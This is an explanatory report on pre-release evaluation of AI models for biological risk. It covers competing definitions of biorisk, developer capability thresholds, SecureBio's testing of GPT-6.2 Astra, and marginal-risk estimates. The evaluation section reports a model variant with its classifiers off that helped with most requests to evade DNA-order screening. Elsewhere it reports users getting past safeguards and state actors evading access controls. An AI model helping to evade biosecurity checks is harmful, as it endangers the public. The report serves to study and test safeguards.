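# Defining biological risk for the pre-release evaluation of AI models

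## How AI models are tested for biological danger before release

Pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's abilities and safeguards before its developer makes it available to users. One branch covers biorisk, which is the chance and severity of harm from biological material, whether accidental or intentional. Testers assess how much a model knows about pathogens and toxins, whether it can guide or carry out laboratory and design work, and whether the safeguards against harmful use work. AI companies have run such tests since 2023. As of late 2026, specialist outside groups and government bodies also run them. These testers share many methods but have no agreed definition of the danger they are testing for.

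### General-purpose models and biological AI models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, handles many kinds of task through language. A biological AI model learns from substantial biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and usually produces a sequence, a structure or a prediction about one. One example is Evo 2, which was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA (the paired "letters" of the genetic code) from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (B. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026). Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter, and in doing so picked up enough of the patterns that natural selection leaves in DNA to estimate what a genetic change will do.

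Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models mainly lower barriers to misuse. A chatbot can combine scattered sources, explain them at a beginner's level, raise a variable that the user did not know to ask about, and help when an experiment fails. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could pass on the tacit knowledge that people can put into words, but that manual skills such as pipetting might stay out of reach. The main worry about chatbots is therefore that more people could do what a few trained people can already do.

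Biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for models that help design proteins or other biological agents, could instead increase the maximum harm that misuse could cause. A skilled group might use one to design a pathogen worse than any found in nature, or an agent unlike any on a control list. In 2023, Sandbrink called the risks from both kinds of model largely speculative, and design tools could then produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions.

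The distinction between general-purpose and biological AI models has since become less clear. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test in which an AI agent must rebuild published biological AI models from the scientific papers about them. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, exceeded the published baselines in some cases with its biological safeguards removed. A rule that restricts only biological models may therefore be less effective than it seems if a general-purpose model can help someone rebuild them.

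Developers also protect the two kinds of model differently. The makers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that can infect human cells from the training data, and Trump and colleagues note that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. Chatbot makers rely more on refusals and filters, which work only while the maker controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people can remove the model's safeguards. Sandbrink observed that developers of biological design tools often published their models' weights.

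### Dual use, biosafety, biosecurity, uplift and safeguards

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful work. Suppose a chatbot helps a novice work out why a routine laboratory procedure keeps failing. A student working on a vaccine needs that advice, and so might a person who wants to grow something dangerous. Both would get the same answer, so a tester who reads only the output cannot tell the two uses apart. Trump and colleagues list the points at which older forms of oversight let institutions see the work itself: a funder reviewed a proposal, a safety committee examined a protocol, and an export officer inspected a shipment. People may start using a model's capability before it has passed through any of these reviews.

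Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, for example by handling a pathogen inside a sealed cabinet. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse and deliberate release of such agents and of related information, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. AI is relevant to both. An AI agent that runs laboratory equipment could release a pathogen by mistake, which would be a biosafety failure. But most AI risk assessments have looked at deliberate misuse, according to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The report argues that AI will bring more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with little capacity for safety, and that accidents may rise as their number grows.

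Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as a search engine, and compare the results. Without the second group, the results are hard to interpret. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to collect information relevant to causing a pandemic. The students found a good deal, but no comparison group did the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even non-experts can find the basic information without AI. An alarming answer from a chatbot is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of uplift.

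A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use of a model. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Another option is to control access, for example by giving verified researchers a less restricted version. Because safeguards should still allow harmless work, testers count both the safe requests a model refuses and the dangerous ones it answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%.

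### One evaluation from start to finish

SecureBio, an independent evaluator that specialises in biology, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October.

Evaluators first choose a threat to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the making of a biological threat into broad steps, from the first idea, through design and acquiring materials, to production and release. Evaluators choose steps where a model's help might matter and build tests around them. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with hard questions about laboratory biology, a task that required rebuilding biological AI models, and a test of whether the model would help someone evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders. It also measured how often the model refused harmless and hazardous prompts, and its virologists questioned the model by hand.

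Evaluators then test several versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum explains that most tests of ability take place before the developer adds safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Tests of safeguards require the version that users will get. SecureBio, for example, received variants of the same underlying model: one with no biological safeguards, one with the classifiers switched off but its refusal training intact, and others with the full safeguards planned for the public.

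The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%, but earlier models had already outscored the experts, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in ability. The more serious finding concerned the safeguards. With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only about 2% of the requests in the test on DNA orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition. Variants with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so an ordinary user would not have encountered this problem. But a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted customers, and a determined user may get past them. In both cases, the model's own refusal is the only protection left. After SecureBio reported the problem in its interim findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

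The developer then compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Scores alone do not settle this comparison. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and turned on the safeguards for that level. It said in the product's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that it lacked definitive evidence of the danger.

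The developer also decides whether to release a model. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after it first got access, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Finally, SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December, two weeks after the public had begun using the model. The report describes the assessment's methods and limitations and compares it with AEF-1, a transparency standard for outside evaluators. OpenAI had suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods. The results describe the model only as it was during the weeks of testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

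### Who does the testing

The proposal to involve outsiders is about as old as the tests. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI ran what Sandbrink called a prototype of pre-release evaluation. In 2023, Sandbrink proposed that external, independent auditors examine such models before release, using both expert probing and structured tests. The auditors would check the safeguards as well as the dangers, and would also test versions of a model modified with extra tools or training, since these changes can bring out new abilities.

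Developers still do much of this testing. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public biological evaluations from 2023 and 2024 includes tests by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as tests by research groups such as RAND and SecureBio.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for national security risks before release, under voluntary agreements with major developers. Biosecurity is among its main concerns, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted pre-release review in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), a news page. The United Kingdom's equivalent, now called the AI Security Institute, published its own evaluations in 2024 and joined its US counterpart that year in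 testing OpenAI's o1 before release.

The European Commission has hired a consortium to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in support of the EU's AI Act. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium, and the other members are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio (2026) describes its part as three years of supplying existing tests, building new ones for threats that current tests miss, measuring how human experts do on the same questions, and setting up the infrastructure to run the tests.

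SecureBio tests models for OpenAI, holds a contract with CAISI and builds tests for the Commission. Because the field has so few specialists, one group's choices about what to measure can spread widely before any government adopts them as a standard.

### What the 2026 White House order asks for

The United States has also created a channel for early government access to the most advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the president signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, gave federal officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination in consultation with other officials. Within the same 60 days, officials were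 to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance for new models.

The order's wording ties the 30 days to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Press accounts often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

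The order does not mention biology, so as worded it would not cover a model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary cyber abilities. The framework that followed may cover more, but the White House was still keeping it private on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open-weight models, and does not clearly define a national security risk. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry.

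For now, US testing for biological danger depends mainly on CAISI's separate agreements. Trump and colleagues doubt that the order's timetable would suit biology in any case. Programmers can often find and patch a software flaw quickly, but assessing a biological risk may take weeks or months. Trump and colleagues would end the waiting period when a defined task is complete, such as an audit or an update to DNA screening, rather than on a fixed date.

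### Three questions without a standard answer

Each evaluator has to decide for itself what counts as a biological risk. SecureBio's refusal test sorts 542 prompts into topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers only, and biology that should be open to everyone. The scheme is workable, but it reflects one organisation's judgement. When CSET reviewed government policy after the 2023 US order on AI, the policy offered little help because the rules on risky research did not adequately define which characteristics make research risky.

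The risk depends on the pathogen, the user's skill, the kind of model, its training data and its safeguards. CSET argues for assessing specific combinations of user and tool separately. Testers have no common method for weighing these factors against each other, or for comparing frequent small accidents with rare catastrophes.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, but gives them wide discretion over how to evaluate and document those risks. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare results across companies.

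## What counts as a biological risk, and why there is no common definition

Organisations define biological risk for different purposes. A laboratory manager has to decide which materials to lock up and which accidents to prepare for, while an AI developer has to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Both may call their subject biorisk, but their definitions cover different events, agents and people.

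### Definitions from laboratory safety and public health

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 35001 is the first international standard for managing biorisk. According to ISO (2019), it gives organisations a process for identifying, assessing, controlling and monitoring the risks from hazardous biological materials. It applies to any laboratory or other organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of these materials. According to *Improving biosecurity with first International Standard for biorisk management* (2020), an article from the Estonian standards body EVS, the standard helps organisations manage both biosafety and biosecurity, so it covers deliberate theft as well as careless spills.

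ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) applies to any laboratory that handles hazardous biological material, except those that test food or animal feed for microbes or toxins. That exception suggests that it otherwise covers toxins. The standard also covers work on animal diseases, but not the risks of growing genetically modified crops. It applies whether an agent is known or new, and regardless of how skilled the person handling it is. But an organisation must have the material in its care, so the standard doesn't cover a company that only runs a chatbot. The standard may change, as it has been due for revision since November 2025, according to ISO's catalogue.

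World Health Organization (WHO) guidance goes further by covering knowledge that someone could misuse. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) counts toxins as biological agents and includes hazards to animals and plants. Its 2022 framework for the life sciences treats biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research as parts of one subject, biorisk. WHO describes dual-use work as work that is "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm" (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024). An AI model's prediction about a virus could fall within this guidance before anyone grows the virus. But WHO writes mainly for governments, institutions and scientists, so its guidance is less useful for judging the risk from a novice working alone.

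Peppin and colleagues take their definition of biorisk from Lentzos and colleagues (2022), who define it as the risk that a biological event, such as the release of a biological agent or material, harms the health of people, other animals or the environment. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers accidents. It includes animals, and crops if they count as part of the environment. Toxins probably qualify as biological material. The definition does not distinguish known agents from new ones, or novices from experts. Peppin and colleagues cut some words from the part of the quotation that gives examples of events, so their version does not show whether natural outbreaks count. The definition is hard to use for deciding whether to release a model because it sets no minimum harm, so even a small spill that made one technician ill would qualify.

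### The developers' thresholds

AI developers define biological danger through capability thresholds, which are much narrower than the laboratory definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but they need not be new.

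The higher threshold, CB-2, is about new weapons and better-equipped people. A model reaches it when it can take the place of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains the terms in footnotes:

- The people using the model are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes.
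- The experts whom the model replaces are world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.
- The model must be enough for the team to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it.
- The weapon could cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying that the new text better matched the threat it had in mind. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company policies, the earlier wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. It looks like more than a clarification, because a model could assist such a team long before it could replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to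 recruit.

Both thresholds include chemical as well as biological weapons, so they cover toxins, but only those that could cause a catastrophe. Neither covers accidents. Anthropic does not mention animals or crops, though an attack on a food supply might count as catastrophic damage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* gives the biological wording as of May 2025. A model is High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop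 a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full cycle of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

OpenAI's levels cover toxins, known and new agents, and both novices and experts. They do not mention accidents, animals or crops. The company's documents also differ in which risks they group together. Its update to the Preparedness Framework treats nuclear and radiological threats as a separate area of research, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one category.

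These definitions may soon be out of date. In August, Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

Google groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google does not define "significant" or "severe" numerically.

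Google's levels do not distinguish between known and new agents, and they do not mention toxins, animals or crops by name. They exclude accidents, because Google defines misuse as harm caused by threat actors. Google also classifies people by their resources, whereas Anthropic (in CB-1) and OpenAI (in its High level) classify them by training. A skilled virologist with little money would fall within Google's critical level but would not fit the description in CB-1.

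### Five test cases

Five cases show where these definitions part ways:

1. **Textbook facts:** a chatbot repeats textbook facts about a listed pathogen, meaning one that a legal control list names.
2. **Routine procedure:** a chatbot helps a novice fix a routine laboratory procedure that serves harmless and harmful work alike.
3. **Immune escape:** a biological AI model predicts changes that would help an unlisted virus escape immunity.
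4. **Toxin:** a model assists work on a toxin that cannot spread between people.
5. **Laboratory error:** an AI agent running laboratory equipment makes an error that could release a pathogen, with no one intending harm.

The answers below are readings of the published wording, not rulings by the organisations.

| Definition | Textbook facts | Routine procedure | Immune escape | Toxin | Laboratory error |
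|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 35001 | No | If it involves hazardous material | Not until someone makes the virus | Probably, once a laboratory has the toxin | Yes |
| WHO guidance | No | If the work is hazardous | Yes, as dual-use research | Yes | Yes |
| Lentzos and colleagues | No | If it makes a harmful event likelier | If it makes a harmful event likelier | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | No | If it adds up to significant help with a weapon | No | If the harm could be catastrophic | No |
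| Anthropic, CB-2 | No | No | If the model can also replace experts at the other steps | Unlikely | No |
| OpenAI, High | No | If it enables a novice to create a known threat | No | If it enables a novice to create a known threat | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | No | If it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous threat | If the toxin is new and highly dangerous, or the model can make it unaided | No |
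| Google, both levels | No | If it could lead to at least significant harm | If it could lead to at least significant harm | If it could lead to at least significant harm | No |

The definitions agree only on the textbook facts, which add nothing to what a library already offers.

Help with a routine procedure is a difficult case because a threshold describes everything a model can do, while a tester sees one answer at a time. A hundred pieces of troubleshooting advice might help a novice complete most of the work of making a weapon, even though no single piece would be enough. Google's May 2025 wording, as recorded by the Frontier Model Forum, came closer to covering this case because it referred to help with "dual-use scientific protocols". The current wording refers instead to "reference scenarios", which Google does not describe in the framework.

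These levels may not cover immune escape. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level do not apply, because an altered virus is not a known threat. A biological AI model that only makes predictions might also fall short of CB-2, because it handles one step and the threshold requires the whole process. Yet biosecurity specialists rank this ability among the most worrying. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US AI Safety Institute, lists the design of new virus subtypes that can evade immunity first among its capabilities of concern.

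The word "novel" is also a problem. The institute had defined chemical and biological AI models as those that help analyse, predict or generate novel sequences, structures or functions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised it to drop the word. All such models learn from existing biology and sample from what they have learned, so it is hard to say when a design is new. CB-2 and parts of OpenAI's Critical level depend on the same judgement.

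Whether a toxin counts as a biological risk depends mostly on how much harm an organisation requires. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers and their colleagues (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), defines biological weapons as living organisms or biologically derived toxins used to cause disease, death or contamination, and tests scenarios with at least 100 casualties. A toxin could meet that standard, but it could hardly meet the COVID-19 standard in CB-2, because it harms only people who are directly exposed to it.

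### The missing accidents

All three laboratory and public health definitions cover the laboratory error, but none of the developers' thresholds does. In August 2026, GovAI made the case for closing this gap, describing laboratory accidents as a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. Developers could reply that their thresholds are for catastrophes and that laboratories already have their own safety systems, such as ISO 35001. GovAI accepts part of this, saying that accidents are frequent but usually less serious, and that biosafety cannot replace measures against the rare catastrophic attack.

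GovAI expects AI to draw newcomers into biology. It calls them "gray zone" actors if they handle dangerous materials at the edge of the normal rules or outside them, with harmless or unclear intentions. These actors are the least likely to have a biosafety committee or follow an ISO standard, so a developer cannot assume that someone else is managing the risk. A threshold based only on whether a model helps an attacker will miss them.

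GovAI proposes four first steps:

- People who want access to models with high-risk biological abilities should first have to show biosafety certification.
- A central registry should collect AI-related biological incidents and near misses, using an agreed set of categories.
- Insurers, grant-makers and investors should take biosafety standards into account.
- Automated laboratories should have standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment stops for review.

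Some of these steps would also make misuse harder. Safety training, near-miss reports and containment rules expose work done outside the required procedures, whatever the motive. This weakens the case for defining biological risk by intent, which a tester often cannot establish anyway.

### How far the developers agree

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus among developers on a threshold for biological risk. It compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025 and found that they use slight variations of the same threshold, which a model crosses when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Thresholds for some other dangers are less developed. Google, for instance, still calls its threshold for harmful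 manipulation exploratory.

This agreement gives evaluators a shared starting point, but the Frontier Model Forum also lists what it leaves open. For a model to meet the threshold, companies require that it give "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but they do not define these words. They fully agree only on the importance of considering low-skilled people, and several add separate thresholds for experts. The Forum recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because information alone does not give someone a laboratory or dangerous materials.

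The companies also disagree about who has limited expertise, so the same volunteer could be a novice in one company's test but not in another's. Gupta and colleagues define a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not completed a degree in the life sciences. A biology graduate would not qualify, but would fit Anthropic's description of someone with a basic technical background. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of medium skill. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

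Two evaluators could give the same model the same tasks, get the same scores and still reach opposite conclusions about uplift because they used different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Gupta and colleagues with the public tools available at the time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, if the baseline is updated every year, each new model may seem to add little even as the total danger grows, but a fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated.

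### Why no standard has emerged

One explanation is that AI and biosecurity specialists use different terms and divide the subject differently. The Frontier Model Forum puts "biosafety" in the title of its brief on thresholds, although the brief is about deliberate misuse, which laboratory specialists would call biosecurity. AI companies tend to group biology with chemical and sometimes nuclear weapons, and to ask how much a model helps a given kind of person. Biosecurity researchers often work instead with a chain of steps. In Peppin and colleagues' version, someone forms a harmful intention, develops a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, makes a live agent from the data, tests it and spreads it.

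The difference also affects the tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that the question-and-answer tests used on chatbots cannot be extended to biological models, which do not produce ordinary language. Working in different fields explains the gap between ISO 35001 and the developers' thresholds, but not the differences between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which share a field and often cite each other's work. A common glossary would remove some confusion, but it would not resolve the differences between these three companies.

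Secrecy may be another reason there is no common definition. A precise list of dangerous abilities could show an attacker which ones to look for, and a detailed test could serve as a set of instructions. Because of this danger, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends building cybersecurity protections alongside every new evaluation method. The danger is a good reason to keep test questions and model answers private, but a weaker reason to leave the definitions vague. Gupta and colleagues published their casualty minimum, their educational limits and the stages of an attack that they assess, all in general terms that don't explain how to make a weapon. Developers could likewise say how many casualties they count as severe, or which year's tools they use for comparison, at little risk.

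A more basic difficulty is that thresholds describe a model's ability, while risk also depends on how likely harm is. The Frontier Model Forum defends using ability on practical grounds. A threshold for risk itself would measure the right thing, but it would require estimates of likelihood and severity that nobody can yet make reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Ability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

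The drawback of this compromise is that it can leave risk limits vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

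Some later decisions do take likelihood into account. Once a model reaches one of Google's levels, the company may consider how often people have tried to misuse such models, how widely it plans to release this one, and whether rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. A competitor's weaker safeguards could therefore make a model's release more acceptable. The difficulty of estimating likelihood largely explains why there is no common definition of risk, but not why developers lack a common definition of ability, which they could adopt without estimating likelihood.

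Evaluators also assume different threats, which is probably the main reason they disagree. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that testers cannot check every harmful ability and should begin with those that could cause a pandemic or its equivalent in animals or plants. The developers' thresholds do not mention these equivalents. Gupta and colleagues set the lower limit at 100 casualties. An evaluator would test most toxins under the second approach but set them aside under the first. Both choices are reasonable, and more data would not show that either is wrong.

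*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that might have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which means enhancing the viruses in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that state actors who routinely evade its access controls were behind significant dual-use research. The industry's shared threshold is based on novices and does not describe users like these.

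Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to specify in advance who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack they will cover, and what result will count as uplift. They do not expect every study to cover the same range of threats. With these details, readers could see why two studies disagree, even without a common definition.

The last explanation is political. The 2023 US executive order on AI made biological threats a focus of testing, and Peppin and colleagues note that it set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had not produced a standard by then, so revoking it closed one route to a standard but did not cause the original lack of one. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute was still asking outsiders how to assess biological models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for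 Health Security replied that developers and evaluators had not agreed on best practices even for chatbots.

The lack of a mandate may still prolong the problem. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes company frameworks as useful but "nonstandardized and vulnerable to competitive pressure". Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and recommends that third parties judge companies' arguments under rules harmonised across countries. But the EU does have a mandate, and its regulators still struggle to compare results. A law that requires companies to assess biological risk will not produce a common definition unless the law or its subsequent guidance includes one.

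### Whether the evidence supports the concern

Some researchers have questioned whether the danger was understood well enough to justify so much attention. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research in 2024 and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Studies comparing chatbots with the internet had found no statistically significant uplift, or had reported a minor one without enough detail to judge it. Specialised biological models had clear technical limits. The researchers also objected to the theory behind many tests, because obtaining information is an early step and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They warned against mandating assessments that lacked a sound theory or method.

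Models have since become much more capable. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach its high-risk biological level, and the company applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent the same year. *CB Threat Models*, a web page on Anthropic's thresholds, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1, with help specific enough to save even experts substantial time. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature, which makes it harder to argue that biological models are too limited to matter.

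Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these specialists, 70% thought AI already made the development of a bioweapon meaningfully more likely, or would do so within two to three years. The survey measured their opinions rather than AI's actual effect.

The evidence on actual harm has changed less. Anthropic did not take its five cases as a sign that Claude-aided biological threats were imminent. Gupta and colleagues ran a large controlled study in which non-experts planned attacks with or without a model's help. The model-assisted plans were sometimes rated equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. The volunteers did no laboratory work, so the study could not show whether anyone would have succeeded. Peppin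 and colleagues' conclusion about 2024 models no longer describes current systems, but their request for tests that cover the whole chain still applies.

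## Which factors raise the risk

A definition of biological risk specifies which harms count. To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, an evaluator also has to judge how much the model adds to those harms. That depends on what the model can do, who can use it, and what other resources they have.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra harm to expect because a model exists. To calculate it, an evaluator lists scenarios, such as a novice trying to make a known virus or a state laboratory trying to develop a new one. For each scenario, the evaluator multiplies the number of actors who try by their chance of success and by the severity of the result, then adds up the scenarios. The last step is to subtract the same sum for a world without the model:

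Marginal risk = Σ (N × P × S) with the model − Σ (N × P × S) without the model

N is the number of actors who try in a given period, such as a year. P is the chance that any one of them succeeds, and S is the harm from a success, measured, for example, in deaths. Σ means "add up over all scenarios".

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, proposes comparing each scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequences of an attack, unless the other falls enough to offset the increase. The US National Academies use ∆AI to mean the extra capability that biological AI tools provide.

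Walsh dealt only with deliberate harm, but the formula can also cover accidents. N is then the number of people or machines doing hazardous work, and P is the chance that the work leads to a release. The laboratory error test case would count as an accident.

A model that helps each user less can still add more risk if more people use it. In an example with invented numbers, Model A raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% for 100 actors, so expected successes rise from 1 to 3. Model B raises the chance only from 1% to 1.5%, but for 1,000 actors, so expected successes rise from 10 to 15. If every success does the same harm, Model B adds more risk, because it adds 5 expected successes while Model A adds 2.

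Other assumptions would change the result. If each success in Model A's scenario did three times as much harm as one in Model B's, Model A would be more dangerous. A model can also attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Suppose only 100 of Model B's 1,000 actors would have tried without it. There would then be 1 expected success without the model instead of 10, so Model B would add 14.

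### How well the terms are known

The closest published match to this formula comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti estimated the yearly risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people, starts an epidemic on purpose. The model multiplies six numbers, and Righetti rated the evidence for each:

| Term in the formula | Righetti's number | Evidence available |
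|---|---|---|
| Actors who try | People with the relevant education and enough money | High |
| Actors who try | Share of them who would try in a given year | Low |
| Chance of success | Success in the laboratory under good conditions | Low |
| Chance of success | Success in real conditions, where the authorities may intervene | Medium |
| Chance of success | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | Low |
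| Severity | Deaths once an epidemic has begun | High |

Researchers can count graduates and use natural pandemics to estimate a range for the number of deaths. They know far less about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, because attempts are rare, though security agencies may have private data. Experts also disagree about how many people could succeed in a laboratory. Controlled trials could narrow that disagreement, but they can't show how many people want to cause an epidemic.

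Righetti then estimated the effect of a hypothetical AI system that passed two tests: it would enable a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a known virus, and it would help attackers produce plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, a marginal risk of about 12,000 deaths a year.

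Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic are very uncertain. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without the system is higher than the central estimate with it.

The terms also affect each other. Walsh gives the example of an attacker who chooses a more harmful strain of a bacterium. The strain may be harder to obtain, which would lower the chance of success. It would make people sicker, but an unusual and severe illness may also bring a stronger public health response, which would limit the harm. Changing one term while holding the others fixed is therefore a simplification, though Walsh thinks comparisons may require it.

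### Ability and the skill a user needs

A more capable model raises the risk most when it helps with a step where people usually fail. Suppose one step in a chain succeeds 90% of the time and another only 5%. Raising the first to 95% increases the overall chance of success by about 6%, while raising the second to 10% doubles it.

Walsh rated three steps of a biological attack as easy (forming the intention, making a plan and obtaining biological data), creating and testing the pathogen as hard, and spreading it as somewhere in between. Walsh stressed that these ratings were one author's judgements, but they explain why a chatbot that repeats textbook facts adds so little risk, since the step it helps with was never the main obstacle.

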